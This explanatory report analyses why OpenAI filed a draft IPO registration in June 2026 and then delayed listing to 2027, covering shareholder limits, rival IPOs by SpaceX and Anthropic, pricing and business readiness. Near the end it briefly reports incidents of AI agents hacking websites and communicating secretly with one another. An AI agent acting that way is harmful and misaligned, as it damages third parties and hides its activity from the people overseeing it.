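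The company has 120 days to register. Registering gives it the reporting duties of a listed company without raising money or listing its shares on an exchange. Most companies that expect to have to register would rather hold an IPO.

Until 2012 the limit was 500 holders of any kind. Google passed it in 2003, after years of paying employees partly in stock, and had to register by 29 April 2004. It filed its S-1 that day. Google was profitable and did not urgently need the money, but once it had to publish its accounts anyway, it had much less reason to stay private.

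Facebook's case shows how companies can try to keep their number of shareholders down. In January 2011 Goldman Sachs planned a fund through which its clients could buy up to $1.5 billion of Facebook stock. The fund would have counted as a single holder. After heavy press coverage, Goldman offered it only to clients outside the United States. Facebook told the investors that it expected to pass 500 holders during 2011 and to start reporting publicly by the end of April 2012. It filed its S-1 in February 2012 and listed that May.

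The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the limit on a private company's shareholders of record to its present level and excluded employees' shares received as pay. OpenAI can therefore give stock to thousands of employees without coming closer to the limit. In March, OpenAI announced that several exchange-traded funds run by ARK Invest would include its stock. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in those funds, but each fund usually counts as only one shareholder of OpenAI.

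The individuals who invested over $3 billion through banks could add more to the holder count. If each had bought $1 million of shares directly, they would have added about 3,000 holders, enough to exceed the limit at once. They almost certainly invested through pooled vehicles, like the one Goldman planned for Facebook, which keep the holder count down. But the SEC's rules count the people behind a vehicle if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the vehicle's main purpose is to get around the limit.

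OpenAI has not published its number of holders, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to the limit. It was probably below the limit at the end of 2025, because otherwise it would have had to register by 30 April 2026, and its accounts were still private when it announced the draft S-1 in June. If it is over the limit on 31 December 2026, it will have until 30 April 2027 to register. The draft S-1 already contains most of the information it would need to do so. Section 12(g) could have been a reason to prepare the filing, but there is no evidence that it forced OpenAI to file.

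### Letting employees sell

Employees' shares may not count towards the limit, but employees still want to sell them. At a private company they mostly have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company agrees a price with the buyers and usually caps how much each person can sell. Employees then have at least 20 business days to decide whether to sell. The buyers pay the employees, so the company raises no money from the sale.

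OpenAI used this method in October 2025, when current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a valuation of $500 billion. The company had authorized sales of up to $10.3 billion, which suggests that many employees preferred to keep their shares. Those who did gained on paper. In March 2026 new investors valued the company at $730 billion before their investment, which put the share price about 46% higher than in October. If the stock had traded on an exchange, employees could have sold a few shares each month instead of deciding all at once how many to sell at a price that was soon out of date.

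Another tender offer, like the one Axios reported in June 2026, could increase the number of holders of record counted under Section 12(g). The exclusion for employees' shares does not cover outsiders who buy them, so a company that wants to stay under the threshold has to limit the buyers to a few large funds, preferably ones that already own its stock.

Those funds are also the investors OpenAI asks for new capital. This hardly mattered in March, because the suppliers provided most of the money. But if employees had wanted to sell another $6.6 billion of stock in the autumn, and buyers had been willing to put only $11 billion into new or existing shares, OpenAI would have been left with $4.4 billion, enough to cover about a month of its losses.

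## What the rival listings changed

When OpenAI asked investors for money in the autumn of 2026, they could instead buy SpaceX shares on the stock exchange, and Anthropic was about to list. SpaceX's IPO had been the largest in history, and Anthropic's then surpassed it. Both companies were moving towards a listing when OpenAI announced its draft S-1, so many observers took the filing as a response to theirs, though the dates only partly support that reading.

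### From Anthropic's draft to Anthropic's listing

On 28 May 2026 Anthropic announced a $65 billion private round at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) pointed out that this valued Anthropic above OpenAI for the first time. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 that day, which gave it "the option to go public" once the SEC finished its review. A week later OpenAI announced its own filing and also called it an option.

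SpaceX went public first. It raised about $75 billion at $135 a share, and the stock closed at $160.95 on 12 June, its first day of trading, according to Michigan Public (2026). Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares End First Week of Trading Up 37% From IPO Price* (2026) put the company's market value at $2.4 trillion on 18 June, after a two-day fall of 8.3%. SpaceX raised more than $85 billion in total in June, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Shares of SpaceX Fall Below Price of Wall Street Debut* (2026). Underwriters can usually sell up to 15% more shares than planned, which would account for the extra $10 billion.

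SpaceX's stock had lost its gains by 15 July, when it slipped to $134, just below the IPO price. *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributed the fall to profit-taking and worries about the company's valuation and debt. *SpaceX IPO Share Price Slumps Over 50% From Its Peak* (Holloway, 2026) reported that the stock had lost more than half of its peak value by 4 September. Bloomberg's figures imply a price of about $202 on 16 June. If that was close to the peak, the shares had fallen to around $100 by September, roughly a quarter below the IPO price.

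SpaceX is best known for rockets and satellites, but it became an AI company in February 2026 when it merged with xAI, the Musk company that makes the Grok chatbot. The merger valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Michigan Public's *SpaceX stock lifts off, rising above its IPO price* (2026) reported that SpaceX told investors in its filing that it was committing further to AI. Still, SpaceX competes with OpenAI more for investors and chips than for customers, and because its share price depends on rocket launches, it is a poor guide to what ChatGPT is worth.

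Anthropic is a much closer match. It priced its IPO on 18 November at $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and reached $114.99, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They then lost about half of their gain and closed at $97.17. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026).

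The first sale of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion. When the offering closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that the underwriters had bought all 147 million additional shares their option allowed, which brought the total to $93.5 billion.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 12 June 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| Offer price | $135 | $83 |
| Raised in the initial sale | $75 billion | $81.3 billion |
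| Raised with the extra shares | More than $85 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Valuation at the offer price | $1.77 trillion | About $1.5 trillion |
| First-day close | $160.95 (up 19%) | $97.17 (up 17%) |

A first-day rise pleases the buyers, but it also means that the company could have charged more. If Anthropic and the few existing holders who sold alongside it had received the closing price for all 1.127 billion shares, they would have collected

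($97.17 − $83) × 1.127 billion = $16 billion

more. No company can count on getting the full closing price for such a large block of stock, so the true cost is smaller. But OpenAI would have to expect a cost of this kind if it listed.

### Drawing on the same investors

In June 2026, the three companies planning to list were together worth $3.6 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026). Only a small part of that would go on sale at first. SpaceX's $75 billion offering, for example, was about 4% of the company. But investors would also need money to buy the shares that existing owners sell later. interactive investor's *SpaceX IPO* cites an estimate by the consultancy Capital Economics that another $750 billion of stock would reach the market if the three companies each let 25% of their shares trade freely.

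SpaceX's owners could start selling within months. Its prospectus let most of them sell up to 20% of their restricted shares when the company first reported quarterly results, or 30% if the stock was doing well enough. They could sell another 28% around the third-quarter results, in October or November, whatever the stock price. OpenAI was trying to close its private round at that time, and Anthropic was preparing to list.

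Some of the money Anthropic raised came from OpenAI's backers. Alongside its IPO, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of stock to seven technology companies in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers that is not registered with the SEC. The buyers were Nvidia and Microsoft, which had both invested in OpenAI in March; Broadcom, which designs chips with OpenAI; and Google, AMD, Micron and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Suppliers and partners provided most of the money in OpenAI's March round, so a rival that can also sell stock to them competes with OpenAI for its main source of capital.

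Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its IPO shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The full 20% of the initial sale would be about $16 billion, compared with the roughly $3 billion OpenAI raised from individuals through banks in March. Some of those buyers presumably wanted a stake in any leading AI company and would have bought OpenAI's shares if Anthropic's had not been available.

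None of this proves that the money was running out. Public investors absorbed SpaceX's shares in June and paid more than the planned price for Anthropic's in November, even though the market was falling and SpaceX's buyers had lost money. Altman told Semafor that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply (repeated in Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Anthropic's pricing supports his claim for its own shares.

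Meanwhile, OpenAI was struggling to sell $20 billion of private stock. Investors clearly had the money, so either they preferred Anthropic or they found OpenAI too expensive. A rival's listing makes either problem worse by giving dissatisfied investors an easy alternative, but OpenAI would have had the problem even if the rival had stayed private.

### Accounts and prices side by side

Anthropic's S-1 gave investors audited figures to compare with what they knew about OpenAI. The comparison was unflattering to OpenAI. The table gives the figures in billions of dollars, with OpenAI's taken from press reports.

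| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | 13.1 | 4.6 |
| Revenue in the first half of 2026 | About 12.4 | 16.2 |
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | 10.0 | 16.8 |
| Operating loss in the third quarter | 13.5 | 0.57 |

In 2025 OpenAI had nearly three times Anthropic's revenue. By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was well above OpenAI's, and it lost about 3.4 cents for every dollar of revenue, while OpenAI lost $1.35. As recently as January 2026, Anthropic expected to break even in 2028 and OpenAI in 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI planning IPO for late 2026, fears Anthropic might go public first*.

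Anthropic also reported a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Stan attributes much of it to a one-off charge, and the operating loss in the third quarter was tiny, so the total is a very poor measure of what it costs to run the company. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 also contained a large non-cash charge. The two companies may count sales through cloud partners differently. If Anthropic records the full price a customer pays and OpenAI records only its own share, Anthropic's revenue lead is smaller than the table shows, but no plausible adjustment of that kind would close the gap in operating losses.

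With revenue and a share price for Anthropic, anyone can work out what OpenAI would be worth on the same terms. Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $67.2 billion, so the IPO valued the company at

$1,500 billion ÷ $67.2 billion = 22.3

times its annualized revenue. Four times OpenAI's is $40 billion, and 22.3 times that is about $890 billion. At Anthropic's first-day closing price the ratio rises to about 26, which would make OpenAI worth about $1.05 trillion. Both results fall short of the $1.25 trillion OpenAI was asking for in its private round, and the lower one is close to the $852 billion of the previous March.

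That calculation favors OpenAI by ignoring the losses, but it also gives OpenAI no credit for growing its revenue slightly faster than Anthropic in that quarter. An investor who expects OpenAI to keep growing faster, or who values its enormous number of ChatGPT users, could reasonably pay a higher ratio. But OpenAI would now have to argue for the higher ratio, whereas before November it could choose its own comparisons.

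A rival's price can also help OpenAI. Anthropic's listing showed that public investors would value a company that trains AI models, with founder control and heavy compute commitments, at $1.5 trillion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) describes this as a benchmark for a possible OpenAI listing, while noting that some had earlier expected $2 trillion. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in its last completed round, so the benchmark is favorable even after a discount for its larger losses. It would be a problem mainly if OpenAI were already seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

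### Cash and tradable shares

Anthropic itself received $117.6 billion before fees, with $91.6 billion from the IPO and $26.0 billion from the private placement. Its S-1 had reported $131 billion of unspent money, so it would have close to $250 billion if it had spent nothing since then. OpenAI should end 2026 with about $113 billion, if it started the year with $25 billion, collected the $122 billion from March and the $11 billion from the autumn, and used the $45 billion it expected to. Anthropic thus has more than twice as much cash and is losing far less of it. It can outbid OpenAI for chips and staff, or cut prices for longer than OpenAI can afford to.

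SpaceX raised even more, though much of it was debt. By mid-July it had sold $25 billion of bonds to pay for AI and infrastructure, and in October it borrowed another $40 billion from private lenders. Including the IPO, it raised over $150 billion in about five months.

A company could raise such amounts without going public. OpenAI's March round was larger than either SpaceX's or Anthropic's IPO. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic* (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026) made this comparison for SpaceX's. The more important difference is who invested. Not counting what its suppliers bought, Anthropic raised nearly eight times as much from the public as OpenAI had raised in March from everyone except its three largest backers.

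A listed company can also buy another business with its own shares, which the seller can then sell on the exchange. According to Reuters' *OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025), people familiar with OpenAI's thinking cited larger acquisitions of this kind as a benefit of an IPO. A private company can make such a deal too, as SpaceX did when it took over xAI in 2026. But SpaceX and xAI had the same controlling owner, which makes it much easier to agree on what private shares are worth.

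A listing lets employees sell their stock whenever the rules allow. Nolan (2026), in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*, argued in January that an approaching IPO could help OpenAI keep employees and attract recruits who expected to sell their shares soon. That attraction may fade after the listing, because new hires no longer get stock at a private price that a listing might multiply. So although Anthropic's employees became wealthier on paper in November, someone choosing between job offers might now see more room for gains at OpenAI.

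In December it was too early to tell which effect would be stronger. Existing holders sold only 2% of the shares in Anthropic's IPO, so most employees had not yet cashed in their shares. Ghaffary and Lipschultz report that several senior people had left OpenAI or stepped back before it filed, but do not connect the departures with any company's listing plans.

### What IPOs do to competitors

*The New Game in Town* (Hung-Chia Hsu, Adam Reed and Jörg Rocholl, 2010) examined whether one company's IPO harms others in its industry. It measured how the share prices of already listed companies moved when a competitor went public, and when a competitor filed for an IPO and then withdrew it.

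The share prices of listed competitors fell when an IPO went ahead and rose when a company withdrew one. A simple explanation is that investors expected the newly listed company to take business from the others, and were relieved when a withdrawal prevented this. Looking at withdrawals as well makes the result more convincing, because the falls alone could mean that companies list when their industry is overpriced and that investors take the IPO as a warning. That doesn't easily explain why prices rose after withdrawals, which usually come in a bad market.

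Hsu, Reed and Rocholl also found that competitors' operating performance got significantly worse after a successful IPO in their industry. They suggest that the listed company has three advantages. It gets money that it could not easily raise before. The banks that sell its shares vouch for it, which reassures customers and lenders. And it may own valuable knowledge, such as research, which it can now afford to exploit. Differences in these respects helped explain which competitors suffered most and which survived.

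All three advantages have a counterpart in AI. Anthropic now has more cash than OpenAI, and Friar herself had called the SEC's scrutiny a "credentializing moment". But Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue during the first half of 2026, when both were private, so its listing cannot have caused that. OpenAI also had no publicly traded shares whose price could fall. A newcomer's IPO is most dangerous to rivals that are short of money, and OpenAI was not yet short. It had $100 billion in the bank, which the companies in the study rarely had when a competitor listed.

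SpaceX's debut had the opposite effect on other AI stocks, if Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026) is right. Bloomberg described a "sigh of relief" among investors generally, because the year's gains depended on optimism about AI, which a failed IPO would have damaged. A large listing therefore affects how investors see the whole industry as well as strengthening one competitor, and in a young industry the effect on investors' views may be larger.

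Thomas Chemmanur and Jie He extended the argument in *IPO Waves, Product Market Competition, and the Going Public Decision* (2011). In their model, two companies with different productivity compete in one industry. Going public is costly, but it lets a company raise money cheaply and take market share from a competitor that stays private. Each company decides whether and when to list, knowing that the other faces the same choice. They found that a company may go public even if it has all the money it needs, because it fears that its competitor will.

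Some invented numbers show why. Suppose two equal companies each earn $10 billion a year while both are private. If only one lists, it takes $4 billion of profit from the other, and being public costs it $2 billion. If both list, neither takes profit from the other, but each pays $2 billion to be public. The table gives one company's profit in each case.

| | Competitor stays private | Competitor lists |
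|---|---|---|
| Company stays private | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| Company lists | $12 billion | $8 billion |

Whatever the competitor does, the company earns $2 billion more by listing. The same is true for the competitor, so both list and earn $8 billion each, although both would have preferred to stay private and earn $10 billion each. This result depends on the cost of being public. If that cost were $5 billion a year, a company would earn $9 billion by listing alone and $5 billion by listing alongside its competitor, and it would do better to stay private whatever the competitor did.

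This is the best theoretical explanation of how a company could sincerely prefer to stay private and still prepare to go public. But it applies only if a listing takes market share from competitors, and there was little sign of that in 2026. Customers seem to have moved to Anthropic because of its models.

Chemmanur and He also predicted that companies listing during a wave of IPOs would be less productive and less profitable afterwards than companies listing at quieter times, and would hold more cash. They expected companies that listed later in a wave to differ in the same ways from those that listed earlier, and American data supported these predictions. Three AI companies are too few to test this, but an investor who knew the finding might have doubts about whichever listed last.

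### Going first or waiting

Advisers and journalists had been arguing for a quick listing since January. Nolan argued that few listed companies were purely AI businesses, so the first AI developer to list could capture most of the pent-up demand, especially from individual investors. Constellation Research wrote in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* that "being No. 3 isn't a good option", because three IPOs were expected to exceed $1 trillion in valuation and the supply of capital was limited.

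A company that waits can learn from a rival's listing and drop its own plans if the rival does badly. SpaceX's slide in July was useful information for OpenAI, which had submitted a draft filing to the SEC but had not yet made it public.

How much the rival takes out of the market decides between the two. Suppose there is a 60% chance that public investors will value a company at $1.3 trillion and a 40% chance that they will offer only $800 billion. Going first without knowing which, the company can expect

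0.6 × 1.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = $1.1 trillion.

If the company waits and a rival does well, it lists at $1.3 trillion, minus any reduction caused by the rival's IPO. If the rival does badly, the company stays private at a valuation of, say, $1 trillion. Waiting is then better as long as the rival's IPO lowers the company's own price by less than about 10%, or about 5% if private investors would pay only $900 billion. These numbers are also invented. They exaggerate the danger of going first, because a company learns a lot from investors during its roadshow and can still withdraw, though by then it has published its accounts.

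The 2026 listings support waiting more than Constellation's warning suggests. Anthropic listed after SpaceX and raised more, at a price above its range. But SpaceX and Anthropic sell different things to different customers, while OpenAI would follow a company whose business is almost the same as its own and whose losses are smaller. Anthropic has also already met much of the investor demand for a pure AI company.

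### Whether the rivals caused the filing

OpenAI announced its draft S-1 a week after Anthropic announced its own and four days before SpaceX began trading. OpenAI had been preparing for months, and auditors and lawyers need far more than a week to produce a draft S-1, although Axios presented the two AI labs as racing each other for public investors' money.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI completes its restructuring, and reporters describe early work on an IPO |
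| January 2026 | OpenAI holds informal talks with banks and has hired finance executives |
| By March | OpenAI picks two law firms for the IPO |
| 18 May | A jury rejects Musk's lawsuit |
| 20 May | Bloomberg reports that OpenAI is working with two banks and may file within days |
| 29 May | OpenAI is in talks with two more banks |
| 1 June | Anthropic announces its draft |
| 8 June | OpenAI announces its draft |

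OpenAI's January hires included Ajmere Dale as chief accounting officer and Cynthia Gaylor to oversee investor relations. The Information reported that OpenAI had chosen two law firms, Cooley and Wachtell, while it was still raising its March round, and called the choice one of the first concrete steps towards a listing. A company usually chooses its lawyers before its banks.

OpenAI would very probably have filed in June or soon after even if Anthropic had done nothing, because it was already preparing to file before Anthropic's announcement. On 20 May, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026) named Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as OpenAI's banks and gave 22 May as the earliest date for a confidential filing. Nine days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Said to Discuss Adding Citigroup, JPMorgan to IPO Lineup* (2026) still put the filing within weeks. Goldman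 Sachs and Morgan Stanley later led Anthropic's IPO.

The Musk verdict fits the timing of OpenAI's filing at least as well as Anthropic's announcement does. Arab News' *Elon Musk loses blockbuster OpenAI suit as jury says too late* explains that if Musk had won, the court could have forced OpenAI back into its nonprofit structure and derailed the IPO. Semafor's *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that the jury took less than two hours to decide and that the verdict paved the way for a listing. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that a filing was imminent.

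A company can submit a draft while a lawsuit is pending, but OpenAI would have had to describe a business whose legal form a judge might undo within weeks, and then rewrite the description after the trial. It lost little by waiting for the verdict. Some risk remained afterward because Musk promised to appeal, although the judge had suggested that an appeal would face significant challenges, according to To Vima's *OpenAI Defeats Musk in Lawsuit, Clearing IPO Path*. The verdict explains why OpenAI did not file much before late May, but it doesn't explain the preparation, which must have gone on during the trial because an S-1 takes more than two days to write.

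OpenAI's own schedule also gave it good reason to file by early summer, whatever its rivals did. In January it was aiming to list in the fourth quarter of 2026. Anthropic took 171 days from its confidential submission to its first day of trading, and the same interval from 8 June would have brought OpenAI to the market in the last week of November.

Rivalry may have shaped OpenAI's target date for the IPO. In October 2025 Friar was reportedly aiming for 2027. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Plans Fourth-Quarter IPO in Race to Beat Anthropic to Market* relays a Wall Street Journal report that by January OpenAI was speeding up its plans as competition with Anthropic intensified, and that its executives worried privately that Anthropic would list first. By then Anthropic had told financial partners that it was open to an IPO by the end of 2026, so OpenAI could have been reacting to Anthropic's plans long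 before Anthropic announced them. But some of OpenAI's advisers had already predicted late 2026 in October, when preparation was under way. Competition can explain some of the hurry, but OpenAI had started preparing because it needed capital.

Anthropic's announcement is the best explanation for OpenAI's. When asked about its plans on 20 May, OpenAI said that it regularly evaluated "a range of strategic options". On 8 June it volunteered that it had filed. OpenAI said it was making the announcement because the news might leak, but details of its plans had been leaking for months and it had made no such statement. By June its closest rival had made a public announcement and was getting the attention of investors, employees and the press, so OpenAI would have seemed behind if it had said nothing.

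OpenAI may have filed before Anthropic. Anthropic announced its draft IPO filing on the day it submitted it, while OpenAI said only that it had submitted its own "recently". If OpenAI filed on the earliest date Bloomberg mentioned, it was ten days ahead of Anthropic, and Anthropic's filing could have influenced only OpenAI's decision to announce. If OpenAI goes ahead with an IPO, it will have to publish that first draft, and the submission date will show which company filed first.

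## Why OpenAI did not list in 2026

OpenAI's June filing gave it the option to list quickly, but it put the listing off, apparently by a few months, and kept telling its staff that it was coming. Both facts are evidence of why it wanted that option. A company that needed money at once would have listed in the autumn at whatever price it could get, and one that filed mainly to keep up with Anthropic might have let its preparations lapse once the headlines had passed.

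### How the date moved

Two days after the announcement, PYMNTS (2026) relayed a report that Altman had told employees to expect an IPO "within the next year". Lawyers and bankers were then working towards a listing as early as the autumn, according to Quartz (2026), which summarizes a New York Times report of 25 June. The Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI was now leaning towards 2027. Its advisers had offered Altman a choice between waiting until 2027 to list at a $1 trillion valuation and listing sooner at a lower one. Altman reportedly told them anything below $1 trillion was a nonstarter.

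Soon afterwards, Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI was considering listing in 2027, possibly after Anthropic, and CNBC reported that it had not yet held any pre-IPO meetings with investors (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*).

On 19 August Friar told a staff meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast. She was speaking privately, and CNBC got her words from two unnamed people, so *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) goes too far in saying that this put the timing on the record. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) describes Altman's interview with Fortune on 11 September as the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list that year.

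| Date in 2026 | Statement or report about timing | Who stood behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | No decision on timing; it "may be a while" | OpenAI, on the record |
| 10 June | An IPO "within the next year" | Altman to staff, according to press reports |
| 25 June | Leaning towards 2027 | Unnamed sources, to the New York Times |
| 19 August | 2027, or sooner | Friar to staff, according to two unnamed people |
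| 11 September | "Not 2026" | Altman, on the record |
| 1 December | First half of 2027 | Unnamed sources, to the Financial Times |
| 3 December | "We're going to become a public company" | President Greg Brockman, in a memo that Bloomberg saw |

OpenAI had set no public deadline, and Altman's reported message to staff allowed for a listing as late as June 2027, consistent with the date the Financial Times gave in December. The listing was delayed only relative to the internal preparations for the autumn and the fourth-quarter target that reporters had described in January. Friar, the finance chief, had reportedly favored 2027 since October 2025, so the company had returned to her original date.

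### The price

If OpenAI waited because the price was too low, its plans should have changed with the stock market, and it should have moved quickly to list once a $1 trillion valuation looked achievable.

The June reports fit the first prediction well. The advisers pointed to swings in technology stocks and to SpaceX, whose shares had fallen from a peak of $202 to $153 in little more than a week. They doubted that individual investors would pay what OpenAI wanted. SpaceX was still trading 13% above its IPO price, so investors who bought at that price had not yet lost money, but the advisers had seen that enthusiasm for a very large AI listing could fade within days.

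At $1 trillion, Altman was asking public investors to pay about 17% more per share than the March investors had, assuming no other new shares. This figure uses March's post-money valuation of $852 billion, which is a fairer comparison than the pre-money $730 billion that Quartz uses to get a gap of $270 billion. A 17% increase was not excessive for a company whose revenue was growing quickly.

It is harder to see why a lower price was unacceptable. Suppose OpenAI had wanted to raise $60 billion, the minimum that Reuters had reported in 2025. At $1 trillion before the new money, the existing owners would have given up

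60 ÷ (1,000 + 60) = 5.7%

of the company. At $852 billion they would have given up 6.6%, and at $700 billion 7.9%. Holding out for $1 trillion therefore saved them between one and two percentage points, which is worth billions of dollars but is a small reason to postpone an IPO. Altman may have cared more about existing shares, since at $700 billion the March investors would have been 18% down on the first day. The Times's account does not establish whether he was refusing any price below $1 trillion in principle or bargaining with his own advisers.

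The second prediction fits less well. In September OpenAI sought a $1.4 trillion valuation from private investors, and it later sold about $11 billion of stock at a $1.25 trillion valuation. Both valuations were above the reported minimum, yet Altman ruled out a 2026 listing less than three weeks before the $1.4 trillion figure became public. If he believed investors would pay that much, he had little reason to delay the listing over price.

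However, a private sale of $11 billion is weak evidence of what the public would pay for several times as much stock. The autumn round was still unfinished in December, and at the multiple of revenue that Anthropic's IPO buyers paid, OpenAI would have been worth about $890 billion. Price may therefore still have been an obstacle at the end of the year, even though OpenAI had a private valuation above $1 trillion. Anthropic's successful debut also came too late to change the plan, because by 19 November OpenAI would have had to publish its S-1 almost immediately to list before the new year.

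### The state of the business

Some of the clearest evidence of a problem inside the company predates the filing. In the spring of 2026, reporters described a disagreement between Altman, who wanted to list that year, and Friar. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?* sets out what seems to have been the case for waiting. Another year would let OpenAI narrow the gap between its spending commitments and its revenue, prepare for public reporting and deal with Musk's lawsuit. The jury mostly resolved the lawsuit in May, but the other two problems remained.

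The forecasts give some idea of what Friar would have had to explain to investors. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion on computing for research in 2028 and to use $85 billion of cash that year, even after nearly doubling its sales. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured profit both with and without the cost of training models. OpenAI was heading for a small operating profit in 2026 if training was excluded, but would not break even until the 2030s if it was included. In a public S-1, OpenAI would have to present the loss including training costs at least as prominently as the profit excluding them.

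If the business was not ready, the people closest to the accounts should have favored a later date, the date should have depended on growth, and the problems should have outlasted a bad month in the stock market. Friar did favor a later date. In August she told staff that a listing before 2027 depended on the business continuing to grow fast. In the remarks CNBC published, she did not mention waiting for a better market.

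OpenAI's management team also had gaps. Fidji Simo, who ran its products, stepped down in July to recover from a long illness. In August Brad Lightcap left after eight years, and two days later the head of revenue, Denise Dresser, left after eight months, according to 中新经纬's *OpenAI计划2027年或更早上市* (2026). Brockman told CNBC that this turnover was not especially unusual and that people just watched OpenAI more closely than other companies. He may be right, but close attention adds to the problem before an IPO, because investors on a roadshow ask who will deliver the promised sales, and OpenAI had just lost the executive responsible for them.

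Sales were growing fast. Friar's slides at the August meeting showed that annualized revenue had risen 35% from the previous quarter and that the portion from business customers had risen 50%. Estrada reports that Friar told a Goldman Sachs conference on 8 September that annualized revenue had risen 20% between June and July alone. These figures are evidence against the idea that OpenAI was unready to list. Its third quarter was its best of the year, and a November listing would have let it present revenue growth of almost 50%.

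But the growth did not last. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below target, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, reports from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had given investors roughly the same figure for the end of September, so it had apparently gained almost nothing in two months. The missed target implies that it had expected

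$50 billion ÷ 0.8 = $62.5 billion,

or slightly less. To begin 2027 at the $70 billion in its own forecast, it would have needed to grow 40% in December.

Brockman sent his memo on the day the Journal's report came out. He told staff that a public company's business figures would face more scrutiny, and that they should judge projects by how much revenue each would bring in soon. Weekly users, he wrote, "require a second step to turn into revenue". He also asked them to plan around six months instead of two years, though OpenAI would still make some long-term bets, such as developing drugs with AI. OpenAI gave its employees a new main measure of success in December, so it was probably still changing how it ran the business when it might have been on its roadshow.

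These reasons concern OpenAI's business more than its accounts. There is no public sign that its auditors or the SEC's staff held up the listing. Anthropic went from its draft filing to its first trade in less than six months, so OpenAI could very likely have completed the paperwork in 2026 if it had wanted to.

### Altman's reason

In the Fortune interview, Altman said that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" and cited "everything happening with safety". He spoke at the end of an alarming week. In a series of incidents, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked websites and communicated secretly with one another. Then, on 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced a resignation from Anthropic and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of acting irresponsibly. Coxon wrote that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by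 the end of the decade". The day after Altman's interview, Amodei called for AI capabilities to advance more slowly.

*Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports Altman as saying that OpenAI would list when the business was ready and the company was ready for "what the moment is like in society with this technology". When Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, pressed him on the year, he mentioned the work that safety would require and the need for companies and governments to cooperate. OpenAI had discussed pausing when its models reached new levels of capability. He added that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure so that it could make "decisions that are not obviously in the interest of our business".

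That last remark closely resembles his worry in 2023 about a "very strange decision" that could lead to lawsuits. It also suggests an unstated practical reason for delay. If OpenAI might have paused its best models that autumn, it would have struggled to describe its prospects in an S-1, and the description could have been out of date before the roadshow ended.

The safety events of September, however, cannot explain a preference for 2027 that OpenAI reportedly already had in June. The Times reported the move towards 2027 on 25 June, eleven weeks before the interview, and its account was about price and markets. Friar then gave 2027 as the expected year three weeks before Coxon resigned. Altman's 2023 comments show that OpenAI's worry about safety was not new, but "everything happening with safety" refers to the September events.

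Later events also give little support to Altman's reason. If safety work were delaying the listing, the new date would probably depend on finishing some of it. But OpenAI has announced no safety condition for going public, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) connects the new date with fundraising. Brockman's instruction to put near-term revenue first is also hard to reconcile with waiting for society to catch up, though a revenue target does not prevent safety research. Anthropic listed in November despite the same public alarm and its own chief executive's call to slow down. Its IPO showed that a listing was possible in those conditions, but not that Altman was wrong to call it unwise.

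Within days, Garfinkle (2026) questioned the safety explanation in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. She wondered whether it was easier to talk about "apocalyptic fears of the future than concerns of the present". Investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and were still waiting for a way to sell. Safety was a more attractive explanation than a low price or an unfinished sales team, because it made the company look responsible and gave investors in the coming private round no new reason to bargain.

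Garfinkle thought that the safety fears were valid and that several things were probably true at once, and she did not conclude that Altman was insincere. The dates are consistent with her view. In August Friar still allowed for a listing before 2027, and in mid-September OpenAI still had time to publish its S-1 and start trading before the end of the year. Altman gave up that chance, and the alarm could have led him to do so even if price and the state of the business had already made 2027 much more likely. He had himself named the readiness of the business as a condition, alongside the mood of society.

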